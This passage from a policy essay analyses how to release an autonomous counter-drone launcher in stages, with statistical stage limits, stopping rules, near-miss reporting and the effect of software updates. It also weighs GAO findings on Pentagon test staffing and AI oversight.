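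There is a good case for this. Drones are a real threat to bases, and the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) visited ten installations and activities where drone incursions had occurred. The rules had also become hard to follow. According to the Department of War's *C-UAS Policy in the U.S. Homeland*, a memorandum of December 2025 replaced about ten outdated ones. In the invented case, about 41 more people die in a year without launchers than in a year with crew-approved ones, and a review that omits those deaths is incomplete.

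The reuse rule is sound when the system, configuration and use case are the same. Moving a launcher from a quiet airfield to the front changes the use case, so "comparable" could be interpreted too broadly. The record-keeping is also one-sided, since an official who refuses a request must write down a reason, but the release mentions no such duty for one who approves.

The value of a review depends on how soon the owner would otherwise stop a faulty weapon after fielding it. Suppose a one-month review has a 50% chance of detecting an unsound argument, in which case the owner uses crew approval instead. The delay leads to about one additional death on average, because crews stop fewer hostile aircraft during that month. If nobody would otherwise stop the automatic launchers for a year, the review saves 2.4 lives on average, which justifies the delay. If the owner would reliably switch to crew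 approval after the first wrong engagement, the review saves only about 0.05 lives. The Pentagon's case for speed is therefore much stronger for weapons that someone monitors closely and can stop quickly.

### Releasing the launcher in stages

A staged release limits how many demands the launcher faces before someone reviews the results. If the owner wants at least a 95% chance that each stage will pass without a wrong launch, and the launcher has handled n tracks so far without one, then by the updating formula with a uniform prior, the next stage can include at most (n + 1)/19 tracks.

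| Stage | Clean tracks before it | Tracks allowed in it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,500 | 79 |
| 2 | 1,579 | 83 |
| 3 | 1,662 | 87 |
| 4 | 1,749 | 92 |

One launcher encounters about 1,000 friendly and civilian tracks a year, so the first stage would keep a single launcher in automatic mode for about a month. Each stage completed without a failure allows the next to be about 5% larger. After 14 stages the total has roughly doubled, but the chance of completing them all without a failure was only about 49% (0.95^14). Stages that each look safe can add up to a large risk, so the owner should also set a limit for the whole release.

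At this pace the launcher would practically never reach full service, because a stage of 50,000 tracks, or one year for the fleet, would first require about 950,000 clean tracks. But an assessor who was 90% sure before the trials that the launcher had no fault, and used the worst prior that fits this belief, could allow about 4,700 tracks in the first stage instead of 79. Whoever approves the plan should see both numbers, because that belief is hard to defend for a neural network.

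The owner can collect clean tracks with less risk by starting with crew approval at every site. The computer still orders launches, and the log records each order before the crew accepts or rejects it. A year of this adds 50,000 tracks. If the computer orders no wrong launch in that time, the total rises to 51,500, and the first automatic stage can run for 2,710 tracks, or about 20 days of operation by the whole fleet. But crews stop fewer hostile aircraft than automatic mode would, so about 13 more people die that year if the safety argument is sound. The toll is high in wartime but low in peacetime, when few hostile aircraft come.

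Stages should also count difficult tracks separately. About one track in 50 comes from an aircraft that is damaged, off course or silent, so the first stage of 79 would include only one or two, and handling the rest correctly would prove very little. It makes sense to define a stage as, say, 50 difficult tracks, however long that takes. It also makes sense to change only one thing between stages, because a problem will be harder to trace if the owner moves the launcher to a busier airfield and allows night operation in the same week.

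### When to stop

The updating formula is a poor guide to what to do after a failure. Suppose the launcher fires at a friendly aircraft on the last track of the first stage. With the uniform prior, the formula would then allow another 41 tracks at the same 95% confidence, about half of what it would have allowed after a stage without failures. A sensible owner would find out what happened before letting the launcher continue.

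A stopping rule should therefore come from outside the formula, and the owner should write it before the release begins. The most important rule is that any wrong launch, or any order for one that the crew blocks, takes every site out of automatic mode until someone has found the cause. In the invented case, if the safety argument is sound, a week with crew approval instead of automatic mode leads to about 0.25 additional deaths on average. If the argument is unsound, a week in automatic mode kills about ten people. An unnecessary pause therefore does much less harm than staying in automatic mode when the argument is unsound, although a pause would do more harm during a heavy raid.

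This rule greatly improves the figures for automatic mode in the earlier table. If the argument is unsound, the first wrong engagement comes after about a week, and the launchers spend the rest of the year under crew approval. The worst case falls from 506 deaths to about 38, and the average from 11.1 to about 6.5. Crew approval still has a better worst case, at 28 deaths, but the gap is now small. The calculation assumes that someone notices the first wrong engagement at once and that the launchers don't all fail together, so the fleet limits still matter.

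The owner can use near misses to decide when to pause, before anyone dies. The launcher's fault tree and event tree predicted five swapped track labels a year across the fleet, or about 0.27 in a stage of 2,710 tracks. Suppose the owner pauses after any stage with two or more swaps. The chance of a pause after each stage is about 3% if the prediction is right and about 30% if swaps are four times as common. Over ten such stages, the chance of at least one pause is about 27% in the first case and 97% in the second. The owner can choose a stricter or looser threshold, but should do so before seeing the first log.

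The rule also has to cover missing data. A week without logs from a site should not count as a week without incidents, because the site may have a broken radio or a commander who does not want to report something. Treating missing logs as a reason to leave automatic mode gives every unit an incentive to keep sending them.

Logs don't show why a crew hesitated or what it misread, so the owner also needs people to report their own mistakes. US aviation offers a useful model. Since 1976, NASA, rather than the regulator, has collected pilots' confidential reports, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. A military could similarly send launcher crews' reports to an office outside their chain of command. The counter-drone release requires officials to report denied requests to the task force but mentions no similar requirement for near misses. If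 units work that way in practice, headquarters will learn much more about the harm caused by caution than about the harm caused by haste.

### What an update does to the count

A software update can reset n to zero if none of the 51,500 clean tracks applies to the new version. The formula then allows no tracks in automatic mode, and the owner has to go back to crew approval or test recordings.

Replaying the recordings through the new version restores some of the evidence. Suppose the new version holds fire on all 51,500 recorded tracks, and the assessor counts each replay as half a track because a replay is weaker evidence than a live track. The choice of a half is a judgement. With that weighting, the next stage could have 1,355 tracks.

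Frequent updates make this much worse. If the developer changes the firing software every month and each change restarts the count, the fleet never collects more than about 4,200 tracks on one version, and no automatic stage can exceed 219 tracks. The weapon would never leave the early stages of its release. The owner could ask the developer to group changes to the firing decision into one or two updates a year, and to run less critical software on a separate computer where it can change more often. Urgent repairs would be an exception, because preserving the count does not justify leaving a known dangerous fault in place.

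After a change, Directive 3000.09 requires regression tests, which repeat earlier tests to check whether the safety features still work. It also calls for a new senior review of an approved weapon if its algorithms, mission, targets or environment change substantially. Under the counter-drone rules, the criterion is instead whether a "material change" creates a new risk. Neither criterion is easy to apply to a neural network, since retraining on a few thousand new images may alter one decision or many. An assessor should ask for a list of the recorded tracks on which the old and new versions gave clearly different threat scores. A long list is a good reason to call the change material, even if both versions held fire every time.

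### Whether the Pentagon can do this work

A staged release needs independent testers at the start and people to read the logs afterwards. GAO examined both in 2026, and neither report is reassuring.

The June report concerns the Pentagon's office for operational testing, which checks whether weapons work before troops receive them. GAO's staffing table adds up to 89 authorised civilian posts in May 2025, 30 in June and 45 in January 2026. Defense News gives a higher starting figure of 126. The group for land and expeditionary warfare, which would presumably oversee a ground-based launcher, fell from 19 posts to four, then rose to five.

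The number of programmes on the office's oversight list also fell, from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in 2025. Each post outside the front office covered an average of about 3.7 programmes before the cuts and 4.6 in early 2026. The average workload has therefore risen less than it would have from the staff cuts alone, mainly because the office oversees fewer programmes. Some left the list for harmless reasons, such as completed testing or cancellation. But by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 projects on a fast-track path for new weapons, according to Defense News.

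Averages also don't show where expertise is missing. Defense News reported that the office's gaps included electronic warfare, which is worrying for a launcher whose most difficult tracks may come from jamming. Staff told GAO that they had received more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both, and that this raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortcomings. They also worried that the services might use the fast-track path to avoid some required tests. Stopping a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO did not identify a weapon that had reached troops with an undetected fault, but this is weak evidence that there are none, because fewer people were looking.

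Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth defended this trade in November 2025, saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." This makes sense if the acquisition risk is mostly that of wasting money. But an undiscovered fault in the launcher's firing software would carry over into operations and add to the risk he wants to reduce.

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026) covers the Pentagon's programme for responsible AI. The department had 378 reported uses of AI in February 2026. A central office writes the guidance, and the services and agencies carry it out. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that the division responsible for this work had filled three of its ten posts, and that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan were still unfinished in April 2026. A council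 meant to help the services share solutions did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. The Pentagon accepted GAO's recommendations to give the council a charter and address the staffing needs, but officials had told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacancies during a reorganisation.

GAO also surveyed officials from ten AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in operational use. The survey is too small to give a rate for the whole department. Even if the ten projects were a random sample, three out of ten would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from 7% to 65%. Some projects were also at an early stage, when a monitoring plan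 may not exist yet, and the systems whose officials didn't know may still be monitored.

Still, the director of the GAO review described the memorandum containing the monitoring guideline as a signal of what should happen, not a binding instruction. A launcher programme could therefore leave out the logs, or the staff to read them, without breaking a rule. The person who approves the launcher can make both a condition of approval and require automatic mode to end on a set date unless someone has reviewed the data.

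MeriTalk's *GAO Flags Gaps in DOD Testing Policies* reports that the Navy rejected GAO's earlier recommendation on continuous user feedback, citing existing rules that require programmes to consult fleet operators when they define a weapon's tasks, measures and conditions. That consultation can improve the first operational profile, but it comes too early to show how crews use the weapon a year later.

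The DoW Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the Military Services’ Implementation of Joint Interagency Task Force 401* (2026), which began in April, may provide more evidence on counter-drone weapons. It covers how the services test, buy and use them. The inspectors could usefully check whether units keep records by software version, because reusing earlier test data depends on those records.
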